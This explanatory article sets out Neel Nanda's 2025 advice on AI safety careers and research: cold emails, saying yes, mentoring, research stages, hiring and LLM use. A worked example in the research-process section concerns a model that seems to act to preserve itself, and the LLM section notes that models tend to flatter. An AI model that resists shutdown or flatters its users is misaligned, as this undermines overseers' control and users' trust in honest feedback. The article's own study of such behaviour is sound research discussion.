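# Neel Nanda's 2025 advice on working and succeeding inside an AI company

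## Neel Nanda's career and the basis of his advice

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025, when he was 26, he gave a long interview to a careers podcast and wrote a series of posts on how he does research. The interview and posts include much practical advice for people who want to do AI safety work (preventing serious harm from advanced AI) at a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. He covers how to approach busy people, which opportunities to accept, how to choose research and do it quickly, and how to get a large organisation to adopt a safety technique.

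Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses a model's internal workings to explain why it behaves as it does. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can converse, write and code. It consists of billions of numbers that turn a prompt into an answer through simple arithmetic. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but nobody chose them by hand and their meaning is far from obvious. In *About Me*, Nanda describes his team's job as trying to reverse engineer the algorithms and structures that a trained network has learned.

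### From mathematics to Google DeepMind

Nanda studied pure mathematics at Cambridge and graduated in 2020. He spent his summers interning at two trading firms, Jane Street and Jump Trading, and liked the work. He had been reading arguments about the dangers of AI since he was about 14, but he told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice and runs the podcast, that he did nothing about them for a very long time. Near the end of his degree, he had a job offer from Jane Street and planned to stay for a master's, but the pandemic made the master's less attractive. He had a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, who put him in touch with researchers working on AI safety. He took a year out instead and did three internships: at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at DeepMind, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

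He did not much enjoy any of them, but the year left him more convinced that the problem was real and that he could do something useful about it.

Chris Olah, whose work on the insides of image models had drawn Nanda to the subject, then offered him a job at Anthropic. Nanda was about the fourth person on the interpretability team, which had grown past 25 by mid-2025. He left after a few months. 80,000 Hours reports in a written profile that he considers taking the job a great decision made for the wrong reasons. He thinks he gave too little weight to having a mentor like Olah and to his own excitement about the field, and worried too much about whether he would want to stay in it, when switching is fairly easy. The profile also advertises the organisation's advice calls, so it may overstate the part Nanda's call played, though he credits the call too.

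Nanda then did independent research for a while. He reverse-engineered a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic used on a clock face, and found that it treated numbers as rotations around a circle. When he explained the result in a 2023 interview for The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he still called it the prettiest example of an algorithm found inside a model. One of his papers from this period received a spotlight at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. According to the profile, he thinks he was lucky that working independently went so well, and he doesn't recommend it to everyone.

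Sources disagree about when Nanda joined DeepMind, but the best evidence points to early 2023. The date determines how much experience inside a company he had when he gave the 2025 advice. The 80,000 Hours profile gives 2022, and Nanda's own page gives no date. Wiblin, the podcast's host, introduced the episode on a discussion forum with a reference to Nanda's "four years at Google DeepMind", which would mean 2021. However, AXRP (2023), an interview podcast on AI safety research, released an episode with Nanda on 4 February 2023. Its host, Daniel Filan, said in it that Nanda was doing independent research at the time of recording and would join DeepMind at around the time of release. The "four years" fits Nanda's total time in the research field, which is how Wiblin used the figure in the interview.

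When he spoke to Wiblin, Nanda had been at Google DeepMind for about two and a half years. Before that, he had spent a few months at Anthropic and done an internship. He joined DeepMind as an individual researcher and unexpectedly took over the team when its lead stepped down. His present title, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, is Senior Research Scientist, and he still leads the team. His team is part of the company's AGI safety team, which works on risks from future, highly capable AI. MATS is a research training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, and he takes people on mainly through it.

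Nanda initially hoped that interpretability researchers might come to understand nearly everything important inside a model. In the first part of the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that this ambition had not worked out and that he now saw a high chance of a medium payoff rather than a low chance of an enormous one. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes starting with a goal that would matter for safety, then finding a task that can be tested on today's models and shows whether the research is making progress.

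### The podcast and the posts

Wiblin recorded the careers interview on 21 July 2025. The podcast came out in two parts, the first on interpretability and the second, published on 15 September, on careers. Nearly everything Nanda says about life inside a company comes from the second part, which covers how large organisations make decisions, what it takes to get a technique into a production model, and what frontier companies look for when they hire. He also uses the phrase "luck surface area" there to mean the number of ways a good opportunity could reach a person.

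The research posts are a few months older. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), published on 26 April, sets out the stages of a project. *My Research Process* (2025) followed a day later and describes the habits of mind he thinks each stage needs. He wrote them for people doing research, wherever they work. In the first, he thanks Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, as his co-author; he had given it a long voice memo and many of his old blog posts. Its involvement is a reason not to rely heavily on any single word in the series.

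The oldest source is *What's Stopping You?*, a 2021 post about agency, which Nanda defines as "doing what is needed to achieve your goals". Much of the post is about noticing the default path and being willing to leave it, and his main example is his year of three internships. He wrote it before he had led a team or published the work that made his name. This counts in its favor because he did not invent the principle afterwards to explain a success, but it also means he had very little evidence for it at the time. Nanda warns on his website that his blog posts are deliberately rough first drafts with many caveats cut, although he revised this one substantially after feedback.

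Nanda never put forward a single programme of asking for what you want, prioritising ruthlessly and getting into management young, though these sources can look like one when read together. In the April posts, he uses "ruthless" about dropping the less promising directions in a research project, and he immediately warns that people who switch all the time learn nothing. Asking, on the podcast, mostly means cold emails, and much of what he says there is about how to write one that a busy researcher will answer. He tells the story of taking over the team as an example of saying yes to something frightening when little can go wrong. Speaking of himself, he adds that he enjoys supervising people and can have far more impact by making 10 or 20 other researchers better, but he gives no general advice to seek a management role early.

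### Luck, timing and talent

Nanda's advice draws on his own career and his experience mentoring students. In mid-2025, Wiblin said Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years. Wiblin thought seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies and several more held roles in government or regulation. MATS now puts the total number of mentees at about 60.

Having watched 50 beginners do research, Nanda knows a lot about where beginners get stuck. The seven are much weaker evidence that his advice gets people hired. Nanda told Wiblin that he tries to select scholars who can already work fairly autonomously and have decent judgement, so some of them would presumably have found good jobs without him. He is also an employer. Arthur Conmy, who runs the applied interpretability work at Google DeepMind, came through Nanda's MATS stream, but Conmy's job at the company where Nanda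 works is not independent evidence that the training impresses companies in general.

Nanda says his own rise was "mostly luck". In a small, fast-growing field, he explains, a newcomer can soon become one of the most experienced people, for reasons that have little to do with ability. In 2023 he told The Inside View that the subject had attracted him because hardly anyone was working on it and he could expect to be among its top researchers within a year. By then he estimated that the field had 30 to 50 people, and two years later Wiblin spoke of hundreds, which supports Nanda's account of its growth. Nanda also names other causes, including being good at taking and creating opportunities, and he tries to teach these.

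A commenter under Wiblin's forum post was blunter, writing that Nanda has two gold medals and one bronze from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and is therefore a genius, which must help a lot. Published results confirm the medals. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2015 results* (2015) list him with a bronze on 17 points, two short of silver. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2016 shows a gold with 30 points and 35th place, and the IMO page for 2017 shows a second gold with 25 points and 36th place.

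Results like these make it hard to believe that ability played no part, but they don't prove as much as the commenter wanted. In 2016 alone, 34 contestants finished above him, and anyone who attributes his career to his medals would have to explain why those 34 did not all have similar careers. Attributing it to his early entry into interpretability has the same problem, because other people also joined when the field was tiny and do not run teams at frontier companies.

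Working backwards from a success is a poor way to find out what caused it. Suppose that 1,000 people work hard at widening their luck surface area and 20 of them end up leading research teams, and that 20 of another 1,000 who never bother also end up leading teams. The habit has made no difference, yet half of the 40 leaders have it, and any of those 20 could sincerely tell a podcast host about the day it helped. Finding out whether the habit works would also require looking at the other 1,960 people, whom nobody interviews. The same problem applies to talent and timing. A useful comparison might set Nanda's MATS scholars against applicants he only just turned down, or early entrants to interpretability against equally able people who arrived three years later. Nanda offers no such comparison, and without one his story fits "mostly luck", "mostly talent" and "good habits" about equally well.

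These causes are also hard to separate in principle. Nanda's decision to leave the default path in 2020 seems to show agency, but his ability had also made it less risky, because he already had a Cambridge degree and an offer from a trading firm. He told Wiblin he was persuaded partly by the thought that he could stop if safety work turned out to be terrible. Someone without a similar fallback could follow the same advice, to say yes as long as the downside is low, and correctly decide to say no.

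### Whether the advice carries over to other people

Wiblin also worried that advice that helps one person can harm another, and said this was partly why his show had moved away from career advice over the years. Nanda agreed, and told listeners to take everything he said with "a mountain of salt". He described what good opportunities tend to look like, but was not otherwise trying to teach anyone to be in the right place at the right time.

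He then ranked his own advice by how much evidence he had for it. He was fairly confident about how to do research, having seen a decent number of cases, although he noted that he filters for a certain kind of person and that interpretability is a particular kind of field. He was confident about cold emails because he receives them and can report what works on him, but he expected results to vary for some of the tips, such as putting one's most impressive achievements at the top. By the same standard, his advice on agency and on saying yes should rank lower, since most of the support he gives for it comes from his own life.

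His other answer was that people tend to think they need more of whatever they already do too much of, because someone with the opposite bias would probably have ended up skewed the opposite way. A person who commits to everything takes "say yes" as encouragement, while the cautious person it might have helped focuses on the advice to check the downside. He tries to guard against this by describing both extremes and then what he thinks the middle looks like.

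Nanda's earlier posts contain similar warnings. In 2021 he wrote that many people have too little agency, but that some have too much and can hurt themselves badly if they do not check for risk. In *My Research Process* he distinguished researchers who get lost in tangents from those who never start because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity. He told readers to use whichever half of the advice applied to them, since they probably knew which way they leaned.

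That last assurance is hard to reconcile with what he told Wiblin three months later. If people reliably misjudge which way they lean, they will struggle to choose the half of the advice they need, and on the podcast he conceded only that one can "sometimes tell". The more pessimistic view seems safer to act on, and it suggests asking a colleague or mentor which mistake one tends to make before choosing which advice to follow.

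## Asking for help, saying yes and leading people early

### Agency and luck surface area

In his 2021 post, Nanda describes agency as a bundle of skills that people can practise. One is noticing defaults, such as the assumption that a mathematics student must choose between software, finance and academia. Another is looking for opportunities or making them. The person then has to act, and he suggests practising on things as small as refilling an empty water jug. He distinguishes agency from nonconformity. A student who works hard for exams because they need good grades for a job is showing agency, even though this is conventional. How much agency an act shows also depends on the person. A socially anxious introvert who throws a party shows far more than an extrovert who throws one every weekend.

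Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people can increase their luck surface area by knowing more people, getting involved in more things, and sometimes saying yes to opportunities so that others keep offering them. He gave two examples from his own life. He is a perfectionist and often avoided starting things because they might go wrong, so he challenged himself to write a blog post every day for a month. He met his partner as a result, and the practice later helped him produce much of his public work on interpretability. He also filmed himself reading a well-known interpretability paper and commenting on it for three hours, then put the unedited video on YouTube. It drew about 30,000 views, making it one of the most popular on his channel.

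A newcomer's video would probably get far fewer viewers, but making it would take only an afternoon. Quick attempts like this make sense when most failures do little harm and an occasional success is worth a lot.

### Writing a cold email

On 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommends sending cold emails to more junior people, such as a researcher who joined his team in the last six months. Junior people can often answer technical questions and mentor beginners well. People tend to write instead to the lead of the team they want to join, or to a prominent professor, who gets the most email and has the least time to answer it. Nanda encourages anyone thinking of emailing him to email somebody else. For a question about a paper, he would try the first author, who usually did most of the work, before the senior academic listed last.

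The sender should assume that the reader is busy and could stop at any line. If Nanda can answer an email within a minute, there is a decent chance he will, but he has a high bar for spending longer. A request that takes a minute should therefore come first and be impossible to miss.

Nanda advises people who email for help to follow the request with their best evidence of competence. He wants them to boast, because he has to decide quickly whom to answer. To avoid sounding arrogant, they can say that the recipient must get many such emails and that a few facts may help with prioritising. He finds a real contribution to a paper or a software library more interesting than being in a particular lab. A good question about the recipient's work can also show competence. Any further detail should go in a linked document.

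Here is an invented example. The first version goes to a famous professor:

> Dear Professor Hale, I have been fascinated by AI since school and found your group's papers inspiring. I hope to move into safety research and would be grateful for any advice, or for half an hour on the phone. My CV is attached.

The second goes to the first author of one of those papers:

> Hi Priya, I have **one quick question** about your lie detector paper. Did you ever try the detector on languages other than English? I'm about to test this and don't want to repeat your work.
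>
> You must get a lot of these emails, so it may help you prioritise to know that I reproduced your main result on a smaller open model and fixed a bug in the library you used.
>
> My plots and plan are here if you're curious (link).

Priya can answer the second email with one word, and she learns that the sender has already done something. Professor Hale would have to work out what advice a stranger needs.

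Chris Olah, who gave Nanda his job at Anthropic, makes similar points in 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a collection of clips from older interviews. He says that 99% of the cold emails he gets are terrible, so it isn't very hard to write the best one he receives in a given week. He also recommends writing to people who are a little less famous. But he puts much more weight on preparation than Nanda does. He spent a week on some of the emails that mattered most to him, and many of his most effective ones were only a few paragraphs long, but he wrote them after reading five of the recipient's papers. Nobody can do that for 100 people, so Olah's method seems best for the few researchers someone most wants to work with, and Nanda's one-minute question for everyone else.

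### How willing people are to help

People seem to be too pessimistic about asking for help in person. *If you need help, just ask* (Flynn and Lake, 2008) reports six studies on requests for help. Participants guessed how many strangers they would need to approach on a campus, then asked to borrow phones, handed out questionnaires, or got students to walk at least two blocks with them towards the gym (Rigoglioso, 2008). According to Stanford GSB's *Researchers*, participants who needed to borrow three phones expected to ask about ten people and had to ask only six. Charity fundraisers also overestimated how many people they would need to ask, and underestimated the average donation by $17.

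Lake, who later published as Vanessa Bohns, reports in *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (2016) that participants had by then asked more than 14,000 strangers for things and had underestimated agreement by 48% on average. She thinks this happens because people who ask don't appreciate how awkward it is to refuse. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, suggest another explanation, that people underestimate how much others want to help because they assume others are self-interested.

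Awkwardness explains some of it. Bohns and Flynn (2013), in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work*, describe an experiment in which participants asked people to vandalise a library book. Many of those asked protested that they were uncomfortable but did it anyway. So someone who asks in person will get more help than they expect, but some of it will come from people who would rather have said no.

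An email puts much less pressure on the reader than a request in person, and research suggests that just asking may not be enough. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had students make the same request of strangers either face to face or by email, after guessing how many would agree. In the first study, each student asked ten strangers to fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire. In the second, they asked seven people who had signed up or agreed to answer a questionnaire for $1 whether they would also edit a document for free.

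| Request | People asked | Expected to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, in person | 10 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Questionnaire, by email | 10 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Free editing, in person | 7 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Free editing, by email | 7 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

In the first study, 19 students sent 190 emails between them and got about four questionnaires back. Only 44 of the 210 people who got the email completed even the paid questionnaire. The researchers calculated the 2.4 in the last row from those 44, so it looks much better than it should. They also found that people trusted a stranger much less by email than in person, which the students making the requests had not predicted.

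These experiments included emails to strangers, but not the kind Nanda and Olah recommend. The students in the first study sent scripted messages to addresses from a university directory, asking for a tedious favour unrelated to the recipient's interests. The results support Olah's view that most cold emails fail, and suggest that senders don't realise it. They don't show how much a well-chosen recipient and a good question would help. Someone could test this by randomly assigning newcomers to send generic or tailored emails to AI researchers and counting the useful replies. For now, the main evidence for tailoring comes from Nanda and Olah, who get a lot of email and describe what works on them.

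Bohns worked on most of these experiments, so they are not fully independent. The email researchers warned that they had studied only students and that adults at work might behave differently, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *You’re Less Persuasive Than You Think Over Email*. Reynolds (2022), in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*, describes a later study in which people each asked five friends to proofread half a page. Even among friends, calls got more help than emails, and people again underestimated the difference. People should probably speak to a researcher at a conference first if they can, and should expect to send quite a few emails if they can't.

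### Taking over the DeepMind team

Nanda's main example of saying yes when the downside is low is taking the team lead job that opened up a few months after he joined DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had not known whether he would be good at it, but thinks it has gone "reasonably well". He said the worst outcome was that he would do the job badly and step down, and the team would have to pick someone else.

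That is a small loss for Nanda, but the other people on the team could have lost more. Wiblin said in 2025 that the team had about eight people. If the lead of a team that size sets bad priorities for six months before stepping down, the team has spent four person-years on them. Some of that work would still be useful. But Nanda says elsewhere in the interview that it can take months to learn whether a research project was a good idea, so people might not notice a bad lead quickly.

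A poor manager can also make people miserable. In their review of workplace research, Bohns and Flynn cite evidence that bad bosses affect employees' dissatisfaction more than pay, benefits or holidays do. They also argue that managers tend to overlook their own part in a subordinate's poor performance. If so, a new lead is badly placed to judge how much harm he might do, and should ask the team too before deciding that the downside is low.

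Saying no would have had drawbacks too. Somebody had to lead the team, and an outsider might have taken months to find and more months to learn the work. The useful comparison is between Nanda and whoever else would have led it, and he may well have been the best person available. He could also have made his worst case less bad by agreeing to a trial period at the start, with a date on which his manager would ask the team how it was going. Stepping down would then have been much easier, because everyone would have planned for the possibility.

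People who say yes to new projects also need time for their existing commitments. In 2021, Nanda wrote that he had too many commitments and was slowly dropping the least important. He had made himself a form to fill in before taking on anything new, with an estimate of the time and effort it would need. The form seems a sensible companion to his later rule about saying yes, because even a project that cannot go badly wrong can take up a lot of time.

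### Supervising 16 people

Nanda takes on eight MATS scholars about every six months and puts them in pairs, with one project for each pair. He told 80,000 Hours that he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. Four pairs take six hours, which he said he could fit into one evening a week. He admitted that he was bad at getting people to move on, and at the time he had about 16 scholars, who would take 12 hours a week on the same schedule.

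The system works because Nanda gives the scholars only what they would find hardest to supply themselves, which is judgement about what to do next. They write the code, which takes most of the time, and they can usually tell within minutes or hours whether it works. Judgement develops much more slowly, since they may wait weeks or months to discover that a direction was wrong. Nanda already has it and can apply it in a conversation. If the scholars work 40 hours a week, each hour he spends in these meetings helps direct about 53 hours of research.

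Nanda's approach to mentoring has limits. He often doesn't read his scholars' code and hopes it isn't full of bugs, so a mistake there could mislead him as well as them. The approach also depends on his choosing fairly independent scholars, since a beginner who needed daily programming help would get little from 90 minutes a week.

Supervising takes substantial time away from research. Six hours is 15% of a 40-hour week and 12 hours is 30%, before counting messages or comments on drafts, and Nanda does this on top of running a team. He jokes on his MATS page that he has spent "far too much time" having scholars. He can sustain this partly because he enjoys supervising, which he says many researchers do only grudgingly. The same hours would be a much bigger sacrifice for someone who would rather be running experiments.

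People with less experience can start by mentoring one person. Nanda thinks someone who joined his team six months ago can usefully mentor a newcomer. They could offer one beginner an hour a week for a couple of months. If it goes badly, the beginner can find another mentor and neither has lost much. This is a much safer way to find out whether they like leading people than taking over a team.

### Choosing a manager and deciding on a PhD

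Nanda told 80,000 Hours that research and management are very different skills. He thinks the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy or lack patience with students despite their talent for research. Some put their own interests first, and he has heard of supervisors who tried to delay their students' graduation to get more work out of them.

Before joining a team or an academic lab, he recommends talking to its current members in a setting where they are likely to be honest. He would ask how much time the supervisor spends with them, what they gain from it and what they would change. If the supervisor has a great reputation but the students say bad things, he advises staying away. Talking to a former student or two would also help, since they have less reason to be tactful and the unhappiest people may already have left.

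Alex Lawsen, a former teacher whose advice also appears in the 80,000 Hours collection, would go further. He thinks more people should choose an excellent mentor in a neighbouring subject over an unknown one in exactly the subject they want. Skills learned from a good mentor carry over to other subjects, and a small, young field has few experienced mentors.

Nanda sees a PhD as a place to learn, which a student can leave when something better comes along. In his view, a student who gets a research job at a serious organisation, and expects it to go better than the PhD, has already got what the PhD was for. He has no PhD himself and joked that avoiding one was the most important thing he did. He persuaded Josh Engels, who was doing a PhD in interpretability, to drop out a few years early and join his team, and admitted that he was very biased about this. A student who is less sure about leaving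 can often take a year's leave of absence, which keeps the PhD available if the job turns out badly.

He also thinks some people should do PhDs. Students often have much more freedom than junior staff at companies, whose managers may want them to work on a particular agenda or mostly do engineering. The field needs people who can come up with new research agendas, and several researchers he respects told him that being left alone for a while was one of the best ways to learn how. But some students get too little support and are miserable. Companies usually offer more resources and engineering experience, but he expects differences between teams to matter more than the difference between universities and companies, so the questions for current students apply to both.

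### Agency as a slogan

Nanda ended the 80,000 Hours interview by telling listeners that "you can just do things", and conceded that this might sound trite. Two months later, the pseudonymous blogger humaninvariant attacked the whole genre of posts with that message in *Against the Agency-Maxxing Industrial Complex*. The blogger argues that readers enjoy imagining a more energetic version of themselves, then go back to living as before, and that some end up blaming themselves for it. The blogger cites personal experience as evidence but no data on readers. One commenter objected that the blogger was already capable and therefore a poor guide to what such posts do for others. Another disputed the claim that people at the top of their field are good at everything, pointing out that plenty of leading AI researchers cannot dress well.

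The complaint differs from the worries in Nanda's 2021 post, which are mostly about people who take the advice too far. He warns that they can come to distrust anything normal, even though some conventions exist for good reasons, and that others may think them weird. He adds that leaving the default path makes very bad outcomes more likely, and gives the example of someone who decides to try a lot of drugs without knowing how to do it safely. Departing from the default is also tiring, so he tells readers to pick their battles and accept that it is sometimes good enough.

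He also tries to stop people from just enjoying the post and moving on by including exercises, one of which tells the reader to set a five-minute timer and do something about the advice immediately. Humaninvariant would presumably expect most readers to skip it. A survey of what readers had changed six months later would help settle whether they act on the advice, but it would need to include people who read the post and forgot about it.

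When Nanda lists the drawbacks of agency, he says little about its effects on other people. Every cold email takes the recipient's time, and if all senders open with their achievements, those achievements will distinguish them less. Nanda already gets more email than he can answer. He has told so many people who wanted mentoring to apply to MATS that he thinks he should put that advice prominently on his website.

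## Prioritising, moving fast and building skills that companies hire for

Finding a mentor gets someone started, but they still have to produce good research. Nanda's 2025 research posts are mostly about how to do that, and when he hires, he looks for several of the habits they describe.

### Explore, understand, distil

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a research project has three stages, which he calls explore, understand and distil. In the written version, he adds choosing a problem as the first stage. Each stage has its own goal, and he thinks people often get stuck because they have the wrong stage in mind.

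When choosing a problem, a researcher aims to find a fruitful one, and a beginner can take one from a mentor or extend a published paper. When exploring, the researcher starts from a vague question and tries to learn as much as possible per hour. The understanding stage starts once they have a hypothesis specific enough to write down, and they then try to find out whether it is true. When distilling, they reduce the work to a few claims, with evidence that would persuade a sceptic and an explanation that an outsider can follow.

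On the podcast, Nanda used the example of a model that seems to act to preserve itself. A researcher who is exploring might read the model's written reasoning and try different prompts until they suspect the model is just confused. To test this, they could change the part of the prompt that might be confusing it and see whether the behaviour goes away. He later wrote that a project he supervised on this subject started with simple methods like these and never needed anything fancier.

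Exploring often takes more than half of an interpretability project, but many beginners don't realise that it is a stage. They feel they are failing because they have no hypothesis, or they get absorbed in the first plausible idea. Nanda tells them to ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and to change tools if they haven't. Researchers usually get more ideas from reading a model's reasoning than from measuring its accuracy, which gives only a number.

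For the later stages, Nanda warns against running many experiments when one well-chosen experiment could settle the question, and against leaving the writing until the end. He tells his scholars to start writing a month before a conference deadline, because writing often reveals that an experiment is missing. He also wants any serious limitation stated in the abstract, since many people read nothing else.

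Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote this, mostly in a field where an experiment can take minutes. Someone whose experiments each take three weeks on a large cluster cannot explore by trying things to see what happens, and would need to think much more in advance.

### Deciding what to work on

Nanda writes down goals at three time scales. The overall goal of a project takes months, a sub-goal takes weeks, and an immediate objective takes days. In the self-preservation example, the overall goal might be to explain the behaviour, the sub-goal to find out whether confusion causes it, and the immediate objective to rewrite one ambiguous instruction and compare the results.

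He then checks at least once a day that he is working on the most important thing, and once a week does a longer review of what progress he has made, what took the most time, what blocked him and how he could avoid repeating a mistake. He says it is surprisingly effective to ask people whether they are doing the best thing for their project, because they can often think of something better immediately and just hadn't stopped to think.

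Nanda thinks people should make a plan and carry it out at different times, because someone who keeps wondering whether this is the best experiment will struggle to finish it. He suggests writing a rough plan with an estimate for each step. Making the plan should rarely take more than a few hours, and he fully expects people to abandon it.

The hardest decision is when to give up on a project. In September 2025 Nanda suggested a way to drop weak directions without constantly switching. He advised people who have finished a few practice projects to work in sprints of one or two weeks, then move on unless the project looks really promising. Fixing the date in advance means they don't have to reconsider the project whenever they have doubts. The drawback is that this rule favours projects that show results early, which is fine for beginners who mainly want to learn. An experienced researcher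 with good reason to expect slow progress should probably set a later date before starting.

### Moving fast

Nanda thinks the best researchers he has worked with get more than twice as much done as the merely good ones, and that much of the difference comes from skill rather than long hours. He particularly emphasises the feedback loop, which runs from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result. Each result changes what the researcher wants to ask next, so they can't run all the experiments at once. A researcher whose loop takes two hours can change direction four times in a working day, compared with two or three times a week if the loop takes two days.

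Most of his tips shorten the loop. He writes code in a notebook, which runs a few lines at a time and shows the result, and he tries it on a small model before the one he cares about. He trains on a little data first to see whether there is any effect. He also recommends logging how you spend your time and reviewing what took longest. Once someone has noticed the problem, there is often an easy fix, such as writing a function for a tedious task.

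One of the largest wastes of time is spending weeks or months on a direction that was never going to work. Nanda therefore asks how he could find out as fast as possible that a direction won't work, and looks for a quick, rough test of whatever it depends on.

An invented example shows how much time such a test could save. Suppose that each research direction takes 30 days and 40% of directions are sound. Pursuing 100 of them takes 3,000 days and produces 40 sound results, or one every 75 days. Now suppose that a two-day test stops 80% of the unsound directions and none of the sound ones. Testing all 100 takes 200 days and pursuing the remaining 52 takes 1,560, which works out to 44 days per sound result.

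A rough test will sometimes reject a sound idea, perhaps because the effect appears only in large models and the test uses a small one. If it rejects 25% of sound ideas, each sound result takes about 49 days.

| | Days of testing | Full projects | Days on full projects | Sound results | Days per sound result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 100 | 3,000 | 40 | 75 |
| Test keeps all sound directions | 200 | 52 | 1,560 | 40 | 44 |
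| Test rejects 25% of sound directions | 200 | 42 | 1,260 | 30 | 49 |

With these numbers, the researcher does better using the test unless it rejects more than about 69% of the sound directions. But the saving depends on most directions being doomed. If 90% were sound, even the test that kept every sound direction would barely help, and the one that rejected a quarter of them would make things slightly worse. The researcher also needs plenty of other ideas to try. Someone with a single unusually good idea should test it more carefully, because they may not get another.

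### Speed and scepticism

Working fast can cause errors. In the example, the researcher's error is throwing away good ideas, which does fairly little harm. A bug that makes a false result look true can do much more damage, because the researcher may publish the result and others may build on it.

Nanda accepts that sloppy work introduces bugs that waste time later, but he says people can often go faster without cutting corners by choosing better experiments. He thinks believing something false for a few days does little harm while exploring, as long as the researcher keeps trying to disprove it, but that they need much stronger evidence before publishing.

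He estimates, without having counted, that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough. He is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false. Researchers often fail to test a simple, boring explanation for what they saw.

Nanda gives people specific checks to do because, in his experience, telling them to be more sceptical doesn't achieve much. Before testing a hypothesis, they can set a timer for five minutes and list ways it could be false. They should compare their method with the best simple alternative, after putting real effort into making that alternative work, and show readers some randomly chosen examples as well as the impressive ones. Exciting results deserve extra suspicion, because most true results are dull. A researcher in a hurry will want to skip these checks, but they seem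 a good use of the time saved by dropping doomed directions early.

### What companies hire for

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that frontier AI companies mainly want proven research ability and engineering skill. He calls a paper a "portable credential" because good work counts wherever someone did it. People are more likely to take the time to read it if the researcher has a prestigious PhD, and they care more about research relevant to frontier language models. He recommends telling researchers at a company about relevant work and contacting someone there when applying for a job. Often nobody replies, but he thinks it is well worth doing.

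In September 2025 Nanda said that hiring managers have little information and every applicant wants to look like a perfect fit, so managers rely on evidence that is hard to fake. If an applicant's public research is good enough, he said, the interviews may only need to confirm that they can write code and run experiments, and that nothing else is wrong. He finds most references useless unless he knows and trusts the writer, because people exaggerate in them.

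By engineering skill, Nanda means the ability to work in a codebase that hundreds of people are changing and nobody can keep in their head, rather than the ability to solve the short puzzles that many companies set in coding interviews. An engineer there has to know when to dig into someone else's code and when to use it without studying how it works. Machine-learning engineering, which includes training models efficiently, has its own difficulties. For example, a bug may just make a model perform badly, without the error message that an ordinary program often produces when it fails.

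Nanda says that quick code in a notebook is often enough for academic or independent research, but weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers. He says he has no great advice on how to improve beyond working in larger codebases and programming with more experienced people. Contributing to a big open-source project seems a sensible start, since experienced maintainers will criticise the code and anyone can see the result. Engineering skill remains useful after hiring, because a safety technique is more likely to be adopted if its inventors can write the code themselves.

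### Why research taste develops slowly

Research taste is good intuition about which problems, directions and experiments will prove worthwhile. Nanda says researchers use it to choose projects, but also to judge whether a strange result deserves attention or which experiment would settle a question, uses that people often overlook.

Research taste develops more slowly than coding skill because the feedback takes longer. Researchers may wait days or weeks to learn whether an experiment was well designed, and months to learn whether they chose a good project. Nanda compares this to training a neural network, which needs plenty of examples. Someone who tests code ten times a day gets more than 2,000 results in a working year, while someone who finishes a project every three months gets only four results on their choice of project. Even those are hard to interpret, since a good idea can fail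 because of bad luck or a bug.

He therefore advises beginners not to worry about taste at first. They can rely on a mentor's judgement, which is much of what he provides in his own weekly meetings, or do small, unambitious projects that they are willing to abandon. To learn faster, they can predict a mentor's answer before asking, then find out why it was different. They can practise similarly with papers by stopping after the introduction and guessing the methods and results.

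A student who gets good at predicting a mentor may also pick up the mentor's mistakes. In September 2025 Nanda wrote that interpretability had gone through several fads, and he controversially included recent work on small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people might understand. He had been involved in some of those papers. A student who copied his taste two years earlier might have learned to choose the projects he now discourages. So students should probably practise on more than one mentor and keep a record of which predictions came true.

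### His 2025 advice on using LLMs

When he spoke to Wiblin in July 2025, Nanda had spent a few months trying to become an LLM "power user". He thought anyone entering a new field without using LLMs was making a mistake. He considered them pretty good at junior-level work but quite bad at expert work, and suggested treating them like a group of not very competent interns.

Nanda thought people used language models too passively. It is easy to read a model's summary of a paper and feel that you have understood it. He would instead ask the model for exercises and questions, or explain the paper in his own words and ask what he had missed.

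Models also tend to flatter, so he pretends that someone else wrote whatever he wants criticised. He might tell the model that a friend will be sad if it holds back, or that the author is a moron. The feedback on one blog post included a section headed "Slight Smugness".

Nanda checks an answer by giving it to a model from another company and saying he thinks it contains flaws. The second model may invent some, but he prefers that to missing real ones. Wiblin had found that different models rarely make up the same false details, so comparing them helps. Comparison helps less when the models have all learned the same mistake from the same sources, and Nanda warned against relying on the method when the stakes are high.

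Nanda said people who want to learn programming should write the code themselves and use a model only as a tutor. If they just need something that works and will never build on it, he said, an agent can write the whole program. In September he added that his MATS scholars had become strikingly better within six months, and he attributed a good part of this to improved LLMs. He expected deep engineering skills to be "much harder to automate" than simple coding and to stay useful for substantially longer.

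### What research agents could do by late 2026

Agents have since become much more capable than the interns he described. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents still needed more help with longer tasks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully.

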